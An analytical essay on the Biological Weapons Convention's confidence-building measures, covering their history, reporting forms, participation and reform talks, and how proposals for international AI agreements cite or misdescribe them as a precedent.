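# The Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures as a model for AI

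## What states declare under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons, and 189 states now belong to it, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The treaty has no inspectors, but since 1987 its parties have had a standing commitment to fill in forms each year telling one another about their high-security laboratories, their biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease and a few related matters. Diplomats call this exchange the confidence-building measures, or CBMs, and they call one state's yearly set of forms a return. People who want governments to share information about artificial intelligence often cite the CBMs as either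 a precedent or a warning.

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to share information or give notice so that others are less likely to misread them. The idea took shape in Cold War Europe. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states promised three weeks' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, so that a neighbour would not mistake an exercise for an invasion. The notice did not limit the manoeuvres, but neighbours could watch whether the tanks were withdrawn afterwards. Confidence-building is harder in biology because nobody can watch a laboratory that way.

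### A ban without inspectors

The Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins, except in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies. (The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war.) Whether an activity is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A state may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, though the equipment, strain and staff could be the same for much of the process.

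The treaty has no inspections, in large part because Britain and the United States, which pushed for a separate biological treaty at the end of the 1960s, doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a weapons laboratory from a medical one. The Soviet Union also resisted foreign inspectors on its soil through most of the Cold War. Western governments, having seen the United States give up its biological weapons in 1969, thought such weapons had little military value, and they preferred a ban without checks to no ban. A state that suspects a violation has the right to consult the other party (Article V) or complain to the UN Security Council (Article VI), where the Soviet Union, the most likely suspect at the time, held a veto.

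By the early 1980s, the United States seriously suspected the Soviet Union of violating the convention. Anthrax had killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, while Washington suspected an accident at a military laboratory, which was later confirmed as the cause. The United States also accused Moscow of supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) repeated that charge and alleged that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons programme. Many scientists later came to think that the "yellow rain" alleged to contain the toxins was bee droppings. But in 1986 nobody could settle either matter, because the treaty gave no one the right to conduct inspections.

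### From four measures to the present forms

The treaty's parties hold a Review Conference roughly every five years and make decisions there by consensus. According to a report from the time, *Second treaty review conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*, 63 of the 103 parties attended the second conference in Geneva in September 1986. The delegates wanted to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and improve cooperation in peaceful biology, and agreed on four measures. States would exchange data on laboratories that handle high-risk organisms, report outbreaks that departed from the normal pattern, encourage scientists to publish, and promote contacts among them. The laboratory and outbreak measures seem to respond to Sverdlovsk. Technical experts met from 31 March to 15 April 1987 to work out the reporting forms.

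The Third BWC Review Conference made major revisions to the confidence-building measures in 1991. It added a cover sheet, a section on biodefence programmes, and three new measures, on national laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. There was still distrust among the parties. In February 1991, President George Bush had told Congress that the Soviet Union was still violating the Convention, in a report quoted by the Harvard biologist Meselson. The conference's *Final Document* (1992) records concern that some parties had "grave doubt" about compliance by others.

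Later changes were mostly administrative. In 2006 the Sixth Review Conference introduced electronic filing and created the Implementation Support Unit, a small office that the UN hosts in Geneva and the parties pay for. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference shortened some of the forms and deleted Form D, on contacts between scientists, though the cover sheet still has a reminder about such contacts. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told a meeting of the parties in August 2025 that they had not changed the forms since then and that the system was "pretty much set out way back in 1991", according to the session transcript (United Nations, 2025).

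### What each form covers

Every return has a cover sheet, Form 0, on which the state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each of the other forms. This lets a reader tell a state that has no biodefence programme from one that left the biodefence form blank.

Form A, part 1, covers maximum-containment (biosafety level 4) laboratories, which are built for organisms that cause serious disease, spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. For each laboratory, the state gives the name, owner, address, sources of money (including whether the defence ministry pays), floor area of the sealed units, and organisms that staff work on. A state with no level 4 laboratory indicates the highest level it has. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) includes sample entries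 adapted from real returns. Australia's lists four level 4 facilities. One of them, the animal health laboratory at Geelong, is listed with a 90-square-metre laboratory, two animal units, and a combined space of 350 square metres that includes an insectary.

These declarations address doubts about what high-containment laboratories do and who funds them. But the containment threshold for declaring a laboratory is a weakness. For *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of them from national delegations. Several pointed out that much research on dangerous pathogens needs only biosafety level 2 or 3 and may never be declared.

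Part 2 of Form A, on biodefence, is far more detailed. Defensive research can look a lot like preparation for an attack, because testing a vaccine or a detector may require growing the pathogen and perhaps spraying it. So a state with a programme describes its aims, budget, contractors and chain of command. For each main facility, it also reports the laboratory space at each safety level, the split between military and civilian staff, the year's publications and any outdoor aerosol studies. Germany's sample entry for 2011 puts defence ministry funding at about €9.13 million. It lists 65 staff, 41 of them military, at the armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich, and 1,325 square metres of laboratories, none at safety level 4. It reports no outdoor aerosol studies there.

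On Form B, states report outbreaks that "seem to deviate from the normal pattern". The parties acknowledged in 2011 that no universal standard exists for what counts as a deviation, but they list warning signs, including a cause that doctors cannot readily determine, an organism foreign to the region, and an outbreak near a laboratory listed on Form A. The reports are meant to give other governments an innocent explanation, or at least an early one, before they suspect something worse. A link to a national or international website that already has the information can be enough.

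In Form C, which is looser, states describe their policy on publishing biological research. Under a 1991 recommendation, basic research should generally be unclassified. Secret research invites suspicion, and a government can use this form to show how much of its biological research is secret. In Form E, states answer yes or no on whether they have laws, regulations or other measures covering biological weapons, exports and imports of pathogens, and laboratory safety and security. These answers bear on the worry that a government may have signed the treaty without making it binding on its own companies and scientists.

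States use Form F to declare offensive and defensive biological programmes going back to 1 January 1946. A state that once had weapons can explain what it made and what became of it, so that old buildings or documents are not mistaken for signs of a current programme. Form G lists factories that make licensed human vaccines. These factories have the skills and equipment to grow micro-organisms in bulk, and an outsider might wonder whether they also grow agents for weapons. The form does not cover animal vaccine factories. Russia has proposed that states declare these too, along with any military biological work they carry out abroad, but several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought the proposals were politically motivated.

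### From the ministries to the website

No single ministry holds all this information. Each state names a national contact point, often in the foreign ministry, who has to collect it. The health ministry supplies data on human disease, the agriculture ministry on animal disease and the defence ministry on biodefence. Sometimes the contact point also needs data from provinces, universities and trade associations. UNODA recommends a meeting of the ministries in January, reminders in early February and a full draft by mid-March. The return for the previous calendar year is due on 15 April. Feakes reported that in many countries the contact point has no legal power to make anyone answer.

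In its return for 2007, due in April 2008, Britain used Form B to report foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey, with 238 animals affected at eight premises. Under "suspected source" it wrote "Laboratory escape". This is about as candid as returns get, but the information was already public by then, and the entry links to the agriculture ministry's pages on the investigation. This fits what several interviewees told Shearer and colleagues, that states are unlikely to share incriminating facts, or anything that others could not find elsewhere.

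The same year's Form G lists two influenza vaccine plants near Liverpool and an anthrax vaccine maker at Porton Down. On Form F, Britain declares that the government made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax at Porton during the Second World War, for use against enemy livestock. A foreign intelligence service that discovered both the vaccine maker and the wartime work on its own might have found the combination sinister. The government also states on the forms that it destroyed the stockpile after the war and had abandoned offensive work by 1957.

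The contact point sends the finished return to the support unit, usually by email, though an online platform now exists. The state decides whether the unit posts the return publicly or restricts it to other states parties, behind a password.

The Convention's Implementation Support Unit, which has four staff, collects, counts and circulates states' returns and trains officials who need help, but it has no mandate to assess the returns. Shearer and colleagues found that the Convention has no formal capacity to compile or summarise the data, and no formal process for following up with a state about gaps in its return. A government that doubts another's entry can raise it privately or ask for a consultative meeting under Article V.

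Corrections therefore depend largely on the state that made the mistake. Britain first filed its history of offensive work in 1992. Twenty years later it added wartime experiments on spreading animal diseases, after its own officials came across the files during a routine review at the National Archives.

### What "politically binding" means

States disagree about whether they must file CBMs or whether the 1986 Review Conference merely encouraged them to. The treaty text does not mention CBMs, which rest on decisions of the Review Conferences. Shearer and colleagues trace the description of CBMs as "politically binding" to the 1986 conference. The term means roughly that governments have committed themselves without taking on a legal duty.

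The wording supports both the view that participation is mandatory and the view that it is voluntary. In 1986 the parties decided by consensus that they "are to implement" the measures. UNODA concludes from this that every party is required to participate, although its guide has no formal status. The Third BWC Review Conference used the same phrase in 1991, but a few paragraphs earlier its declaration "urges" states to submit information, a word not normally used for something they are already bound to do. Later conferences have only urged or called upon states to participate.

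Those who consider the CBMs obligatory have a fairly good argument from consistency, since Review Conference decisions of the same rank also set the parties' annual financial contributions and meeting dates. Others reply that a commitment without a legal mandate remains voluntary, whatever its rank. In practice, states that take this second view face few consequences. Some interviewees wanted to make the CBMs legally binding, while others would accept that only as part of a wider package that included verification.

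Feakes told delegates in his 2025 briefing that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification", and that states had not designed them as tools for assessing compliance. Forms E, F and G all have "declaration" in their titles, but no inspector checks what states report on them. In arms control, the word usually means a statement that a state owes under a treaty and that inspectors may check, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

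### The protocol that failed in 2001

The parties tried to get something stronger. At the 1991 conference they set up the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". VEREX had no power to negotiate. It met four times in 1992 and 1993, and its *Report* (1993) identified 21 potential measures.

In 1994 a Special Conference considered the VEREX report and created a separate body, the Ad Hoc Group, to negotiate measures, possibly including verification, for a legally binding instrument. Pearson's *Article VII Measures* says the group's mandate also required it to consider measures for peaceful cooperation under Article X, which matter a great deal to developing countries. By early 2001 the chair had put forward a complete draft protocol, with mandatory declarations, visits to facilities, investigations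 of suspected breaches and a new organisation to implement it.

On 25 July 2001 the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States objected to the whole approach because it believed that methods that worked for other weapons would not work for biology. In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the Fifth Review Conference adjourned for a year without a final declaration. The group never resumed its negotiations.

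Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the Convention, "including possible legally binding measures". The group is due to report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

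## How many states take part, and what the returns have achieved

For more than thirty years, most parties to the Convention did not file a return in any given year. Shearer and colleagues note that the annual count first passed half of the membership in 2021. Richard Guthrie, who reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva, writes in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) that the count has been rising since a small dip in 2017 and reached 106 in 2023. Shearer and colleagues count 104 for that year, leaving out second versions from the same state, such as Canada's in English and French. In 2024 the total was 113, about 60 per cent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit thought the year would probably set another record.

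The number of states that have never filed has also dropped, from 62 in 2020 to 35, according to Feakes's remarks in *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the United Nations' transcript of the August 2025 talks. The number meeting the April deadline rose from 39 in 2020 to 67 in 2025. But only 63 states, a third of the membership, filed every year from 2020 to 2025. Roughly 40 others have filed at some point but do not file in a typical recent year.

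The number of states filing returns somewhat overstates participation, because a return has no minimum content. A state that sends in one form, or ticks "nothing to declare" for every item on the cover sheet, counts the same as one that describes every biodefence laboratory it has. Still, many states do less than this under other parts of the treaty. The support unit reports that 17 of the 19 parties in the Middle East have filed at least once, and 12 had filed in 2025 by September. Only two of them reported on their compliance at the 2022 Review Conference.

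Feakes credited the recent growth to outreach and to greater interest among the parties. Since 2022 the support unit has run 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 states parties. His explanation is plausible, but so many states took part in the training that few are left for comparison. Voluntary contributions from a few governments pay for most of the training, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

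### Who reads the returns

Most returns are closed to the public. As of August 2025, 65 per cent of that year's returns were restricted, and Feakes said about 60 per cent usually are. Shearer and colleagues counted 31 returns that outsiders could read in 2023, which covered about one state party in six.

Governments do not always seem to restrict their returns to keep the contents secret. Several of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed pointed out that governments routinely publish similar or more sensitive facts elsewhere, such as in reports to the UN Security Council on keeping weapons from terrorists. Some governments may have chosen restriction years ago and never reconsidered it, and some may not know that their returns are restricted. Belgium and the United States file a public version alongside a restricted one, so a state can protect a few details without restricting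 the whole return.

Every state party can read every return, but few of the officials who write them seem to do so often. At a Geneva workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled national contact points, and about 60 people answered. Of these, 29 per cent said they did not look at other states' returns at all, 30 per cent said they hardly did, 34 per cent sometimes and 7 per cent regularly.

That is a poor readership for a system whose purpose is to inform other governments. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative. The poll of contact points could also have missed other readers, such as an analyst in a defence ministry who studies the returns closely without the contact point knowing. In 23 of the 37 interviews that Shearer and colleagues held, at least one person had experience of reviewing returns. Readers tend to choose returns from neighbours, states with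 similar programmes or states they already suspect, and even well-resourced governments cannot read everything.

The returns are also hard to read because states may file in any of the six official UN languages and nobody translates them. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the Convention's annual budget. The filing platform has offered machine translation since 2024, but at launch it worked only on public returns because it sends the text to outside software. A small delegation with no Russian or Arabic speaker therefore could not use it for non-public returns, which outside researchers could not read for the delegation either.

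### What officials and experts think of them

An interview study by Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security provides the fullest evidence on how the system works in practice. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they held off-the-record interviews with 38 people from national delegations and 15 independent experts, from 24 countries in all. They sorted the responses under 73 headings and looked for themes that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegations and independent experts raised at very different rates.

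The interviewees described two main barriers to filing, the dispute over whether states have to file at all and the amount of work compared with what a state gets for it. An official has to find out which laboratories and programmes count, who runs them and whom to ask. In a small foreign ministry, the same person may also be writing reports for several other treaties and health agreements. The first return is by far the hardest, and after that most of the work is updating the previous year's return.

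Many interviewees also doubted that the returns were useful, because too few states file, nobody checks the entries, and hardly anyone analyses them. Officials who believe this have little reason to spend two weeks on the forms, and each country that stops filing makes the collection less useful to the others. Shearer and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle of poor participation.

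Recent figures suggest that this cycle, though plausible, is weaker than it sounds. The number of returns has risen sharply even though the forms and the support unit's mandate are no better than before. Help with the paperwork apparently brings states in without such improvements. Shearer and colleagues found that of 128 states that first filed in 2020 or earlier, 88 took part in at least half of the years that followed. This fits the idea that the first return is the main hurdle, although states willing to file once are presumably also more willing to continue.

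Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that file regularly and only two with states that rarely or never do, so the account of why governments fail to file comes mostly from regular filers. Eleven states declined to take part. Feakes also told delegates that non-filers had given the support unit little information about their reasons.

The interviewees' main concern about accuracy was that particular states were deliberately omitting information. They also described innocent causes of gaps: governments disagree about what counts as biodefence, key terms change meaning in translation, and an official with no authority over a laboratory may never hear about it. A reader who spots a gap usually cannot tell what caused it.

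Some entries have also become less useful. Researchers can now do at small scale what once took large vats of pathogen, so floor space and staff numbers are a weaker guide to what a laboratory could do. ProMED, an online service for outbreak reports, carries news of an unusual disease long before the forms are due the following April.

Shearer and colleagues write that the CBMs "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance, though their interviewees generally thought the returns contribute something. Low participation, restricted access and limited analysis are good reasons to expect a small effect. But neither view rests on a measurement, because nobody has tracked whether a government became less suspicious of another after reading its return, and it is hard to see how anyone would.

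The best-supported benefit of the returns, though not the main one their designers intended, is that governments learn about their own countries. Many delegations said that compiling the return taught them which laboratories exist, who runs them and where the law has gaps. Ministries that had never discussed biological weapons with each other had to do so once a year. Officials from poorer countries also valued the returns as a way to find partners and assistance. These people were describing their own experience, so their testimony is stronger evidence here than it is on international trust. But a government could get much of this benefit from an internal audit that it never sent to Geneva.

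### The Soviet weapons programme

The returns can be criticised for failing to expose the largest biological weapons programme ever built. The Soviet Union ran the programme while it was a party to the treaty, and Russia's delegate told the Working Group in August 2025 that the country had taken part in the exchange every year since 1987.

The dates weaken this charge a good deal. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme in the early 1970s, and the Sverdlovsk leak happened in 1979, so most of the programme was in place before any state submitted a return. The first forms did cover high-risk laboratories, but the parties added those on biodefence and past weapons programmes only in September 1991. The first returns on them were due in April 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It therefore never had to complete Form F, which covers past programmes, though an honest account of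 its laboratories on the earlier forms would have revealed a lot.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. He had directed a Leningrad institute belonging to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did much of the weapons work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992.

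That same year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia admitted in its return to offensive work going back to 1946. The US government considered that return incomplete and in places misleading, and complained through the mid-1990s that later returns added nothing new. The new form gave Russian officials a place to record the admission but probably did not prompt it, since a defector had already revealed the programme and the government had changed.

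The case is strong evidence that a government hiding a weapons programme will not reveal it on a form that nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence about whether the returns serve the purpose the parties set in 1986, which was to clear up doubts about legal activities. Judging that would require cases in which an honest return calmed a real suspicion, and such cases leave little evidence.

### More detail or more returns

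Most reform proposals try either to make filing easier or to make the returns more useful, and these aims conflict. Simpler forms may lead more states to file, but each return will tell the others less. Adding questions may cause some states that now barely manage to file to stop. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 debate, Bhutan argued that small states lack resources, not political will, and that any review of the forms should start from their experience. Other delegations agreed.

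Japan has promoted the least costly idea, step-by-step filing, in which a new state submits whichever forms it can complete, perhaps just one, and adds others in later years. Delegates broadly liked this as long as full returns remain the goal. The draft text before them also included a training programme run by the support unit, and they argued about its cost. Iran wanted the courses online, and the Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, observed that Geneva is one of the most expensive places in the world to hold them.

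Getting more use out of the returns is politically harder. In the support unit's poll, 77 per cent of contact points saw value in discussing the returns collectively, though few of them read other states' returns. Switzerland wanted the support unit to compile facts from the returns instead of only counting them. Iran insisted that any such compilation exclude open sources, and it opposed a new procedure for updating the forms. Several people whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed wanted a friendly way to ask a state about its entries, well short of a formal complaint, but they worried that governments would take even this as an audit and stop filing.

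Russia has proposed that states also report their military biological work abroad. It says that the states doing such work report none of it, which leaves a gap. But Russia has for years accused the United States of running weapons research in US-supported laboratories in Ukraine and other former Soviet republics, which the United States denies. Some interviewees feared that the form would cast suspicion on ordinary health cooperation and discourage partners of poorer countries. One would have liked the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously, given Russia's likely motive and the risk that the answers would be turned into disinformation.

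Other delegations wanted to change the status of the returns. In August 2025 several speakers favoured making them mandatory, which would end the argument about what "politically binding" means. Switzerland suggested that some of the forms could later become legally binding declarations within a verification system. Some delegations preferred to work on verification directly and leave the CBMs as they are.

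### The Working Group's draft

All of these proposals go through the BWC Working Group, which decides by consensus, so a single state can block any of them. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists confidence-building and verification separately among the seven topics of the group's mandate, but delegations trade concessions across all seven.

*Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how the working group moved in 2025 from debating concepts to drafting text, then reached a procedural deadlock. The December session ended without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recounts, and the group scheduled another session for February. At the parties' annual meeting, held the week after the December session, delegates could not agree on a programme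 of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). They adopted their report on the first of the three scheduled days.

The mood had improved by August 2026, though not immediately. The group works from a colour-coded draft, in which green marks wording that delegates have agreed in formal session and yellow marks wording they have agreed only informally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the first day delegations refused to confirm some of the yellow passages they had accepted in private, and that Meyer sent everyone home early to think about whether they wanted "to be serious". Russia pressed for wording that would require the group's successors to consider proposals already made, including its own on military laboratories abroad.

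A small group under a Peruvian facilitator took over the CBM section and tried to balance changes to the forms with other, voluntary kinds of openness. On the last day, 21 August, Iran and the United States both asked for more time. That afternoon the delegates accepted an updated paragraph, which turned the whole CBM section green, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The support unit calculated that 93.5 per cent of the full draft was then green or yellow.

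The agreement on CBMs is conditional, however, because under the group's procedure no state has to stand by any green paragraph unless all states accept the whole report. When the August session ended, states had still not settled some of the hardest points, including economic sanctions, the role of consensus in the new bodies the report would create, and parts of the text on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was optimistic about a deal in December but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie thought that after such a failure many states would not want to pay for another four years of talks.

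The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in a video message that day, Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to strengthen the Convention and warned that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. If the delegates adopt the report, it goes to the 2027 Review Conference, where the parties would have to agree by consensus again before any of the changes to the CBMs took effect.

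## How AI proposals cite the biological precedent

People who propose confidence-building measures for AI usually have the Cold War in mind, and many barely mention biology. Of five proposals and studies published between 2021 and 2024, only two discuss the returns submitted under the Convention. One is Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The other is Wasil, Barnett and colleagues' *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares the Convention with four other security arrangements. The other three refer only to confidence-building in general, and one of them describes the Convention incorrectly.

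### Proposals with a Cold War model

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre looked for ways to keep military AI from starting an unintended war. Their main model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for dangerous naval manoeuvres and agreed to consult regularly. They proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft, along with talks between militaries, more openness about how armed forces test AI, and a promise by nuclear powers to keep humans in control of launch decisions. They mentioned biological weapons only in a list of subjects on which the superpowers negotiated.

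Navies can see whether each other's ships follow the rules, and Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules for military AI to keep that advantage. Outsiders cannot inspect an autonomous drone's software, but they can watch what it does. This argument does little for biological returns, which mostly describe the inside of laboratories. Being able to observe conduct also doesn't guarantee an end to incidents. US and Chinese ships and aircraft continued to have them after the two countries signed agreements of this kind in 1998 and 2014. Horowitz and Scharre also worried that a country that holds back on military AI because it trusts a code of conduct would be exposed if its rival broke the code. That risk may push governments towards something less formal.

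The UNIDIR project began a year later. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper with the same title as the later report, argued that voluntary measures are harder to verify but that being voluntary has sometimes encouraged states to take part. It mentions the Convention only in a footnote, which points out that the Convention's CBMs developed under a treaty, whereas military AI has none, leaving governments with fewer places to negotiate. The lack of a treaty is a bigger obstacle than its place in a footnote suggests, because the Review Conferences that created and revised the biological returns would not have met without the Convention.

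OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab then held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Its subject was foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the measures that the participants came up with:

- crisis hotlines
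- sharing of incidents
- system cards, which are published documents on a model's uses, limits and test results
- watermarks and other ways to show where a piece of content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model
- shared datasets and safety tests

AI companies could carry out many confidence-building measures themselves. Shoker and colleagues argue that such measures are easier to agree on than a treaty because fewer parties have to bargain. Governments that would not risk their credibility on a treaty may still take part. The parties can change or drop a measure as the technology develops, and a small measure can later grow into formal rules. Companies are also often willing to publish safety research, which they can share while keeping their methods for improving performance private.

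The workshop did not test this argument against the biological precedent. Shoker and colleagues write in their only sentence on the Convention that it has third-party verification, like the chemical and nuclear treaties. The Convention has no such verification, and because of this mistake they overlooked more than thirty years of experience with a voluntary exchange of information that nobody checks. That experience supports only part of their argument. The parties expanded the returns with three new measures in 1991, but the returns have not become binding rules. They have also not been easy to negotiate or change, because every revision needs a consensus of the parties.

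### Studies that discuss the returns

Puscas's 2024 report includes most of the biological forms in a catalogue of existing CBMs, alongside measures from cybersecurity and outer space. It also summarises what UNIDIR's specialists thought AI could learn from each field. They called the filing of biological returns "rather scant and inconsistent", and thought that unwillingness had held states back more than a lack of trained staff. Filing has recently risen as the support unit trained officials, which makes that explanation look weaker. The specialists also saw a risk that honest mistakes could increase suspicion, for example if two ministries fail to coordinate and the return contradicts what is publicly known about the country's laboratories.

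At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR presented ten possible AI measures, some with more than one version, to delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates gave each version two scores from 1 to 4, one for political acceptability and one for likely impact. A public commitment to write a national AI strategy scored highest for acceptability, at 3.7, but 3.3 for impact. Regular talks between militaries about scenarios that might escalate did well on both, with 3.4 and 3.5. A UN expert group on AI confidence-building measures scored lowest on both, with 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas treats these scores as illustrative, because a larger group might have answered differently.

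None of the ten measures was a regular report by states on their AI laboratories or programmes. The delegates were also unenthusiastic about new international bodies, which is a problem for anyone hoping to copy the biological system, because that system depends on a support office and regular conferences. Puscas suggests they were unenthusiastic because small delegations already struggle to cover the existing meetings. Puscas also doubts that existing CBMs can serve as more than limited templates for AI, because the technology has so many uses.

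Wasil and colleagues treat the Convention mainly as a warning. They compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START nuclear treaties, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports. They conclude that inspection powers have been vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies, that the lack of verification undermined the Convention, and that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification. Their main evidence from biology is the Soviet weapons programme.

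Their account is imprecise in several places. They write that states are "required" to file by 15 April each year but elsewhere call the exchange voluntary, and the parties dispute which it is. They credit the draft protocol of 2001 to VEREX, which only studied possible measures; the later Ad Hoc Group negotiated the protocol. They also blame "reliance on self-reporting" for the failure to detect a Soviet programme that they date to 1973–1991, though states filed no returns until 1987. This last error affects their argument, because the Soviet case is strong evidence against a ban with no checks but much weaker evidence against exchanging information.

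### Proposals since 2025

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the Convention's unused withdrawal clause, which allows a party to leave on three months' notice after "extraordinary events." The paper also describes how the United States and Russia have accused each other of cheating.

James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks calls for an international AI agreement are premature. He would rather amend existing treaties, such as the Convention, to deal with AI-designed weapons. His reasons also count against copying the Convention's confidence-building returns for AI, because he thinks each extra participant makes a meaningful agreement less likely and that the UN is the wrong place to start.

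Other works discuss how AI could support the Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* suggests that AI could help officials sort and interpret the information in the returns, and SIPRI (2026) also considers using AI to help with reporting. These works have little bearing on whether the returns are a good model for AI.

The more ambitious proposals use treaties with inspectors as precedents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines declarations by states with monitoring and inspections, and draws on the IAEA and on chemical and nuclear arms control.

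### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of voluntary exchange see it as a first step that distrustful rivals can accept. A government that would refuse inspectors may agree to a hotline or a reporting form, and officials who get used to dealing with each other may later agree to more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that visibility between nations could lay the groundwork for verification. It warns that without early agreements to avoid secrecy, countries may be unable to trust that their rivals have no hidden AI projects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case for military research, arguing that the time for AI arms control may not have come and that the leading countries should therefore begin with transparency.

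Critics fear that governments will settle for exchanging information and leave cheating undetected. States have already had this dispute in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. According to Puscas, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, insisted that CBMs must not replace binding rules. Türkiye wanted to give CBMs priority and proceed step by step. Britain argued that a treaty could not replace CBMs and would need them anyway. Puscas observes that states' views on CBMs have generally followed their views on whether there should be a treaty.

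Supporters can answer that the real alternative is often no exchange, and that inspectors miss things too. Wasil and colleagues describe two cases that support the second point. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the treaty that bans them.

The critics' best reply is to point to what happened next in Iran, where IAEA inspectors investigated and found a violation, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Nobody could do the same after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. An honest state can explain itself in a confidence-building return, but other states cannot use the returns to settle their suspicions about a dishonest one.

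There are also options between a form and a full inspectorate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes protection for whistleblowers, including guarantees of asylum, and interviews in which international inspectors question AI staff. It rates both as highly feasible within a year. Since defectors revealed the Soviet programme, protection for whistleblowers could matter a great deal. For biology, NTI's *Strengthening Trust in Bioscience Research & Development* describes a similar middle ground, which it calls enhanced transparency. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group.)

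The Convention's history fits neither view well. The 1991 Review Conference both expanded the returns and set up the study of verification, so the returns did not displace work on verification. The draft protocol failed in 2001 because of American objections, not because of the returns. But in almost forty years the returns have not led to verification either. The hope that a voluntary exchange will grow into something stronger is therefore a weak reason to start one for AI, and the exchange would have to be worth having even if nothing followed.

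### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have made the most progress towards an exchange on AI, though not much. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' view that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This motive is more self-interested than building trust and may be more durable.

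US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. The two countries agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, but their summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so the notification system remained a proposal.

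Neither government seems to have cited the biological CBMs as a model. The planned incident line is much closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It would carry a warning between two countries when something goes wrong, whereas a biological return describes a state's routine activities to all the other parties once a year. A hotline works only if the other side answers. Shoker and colleagues recall that during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary.

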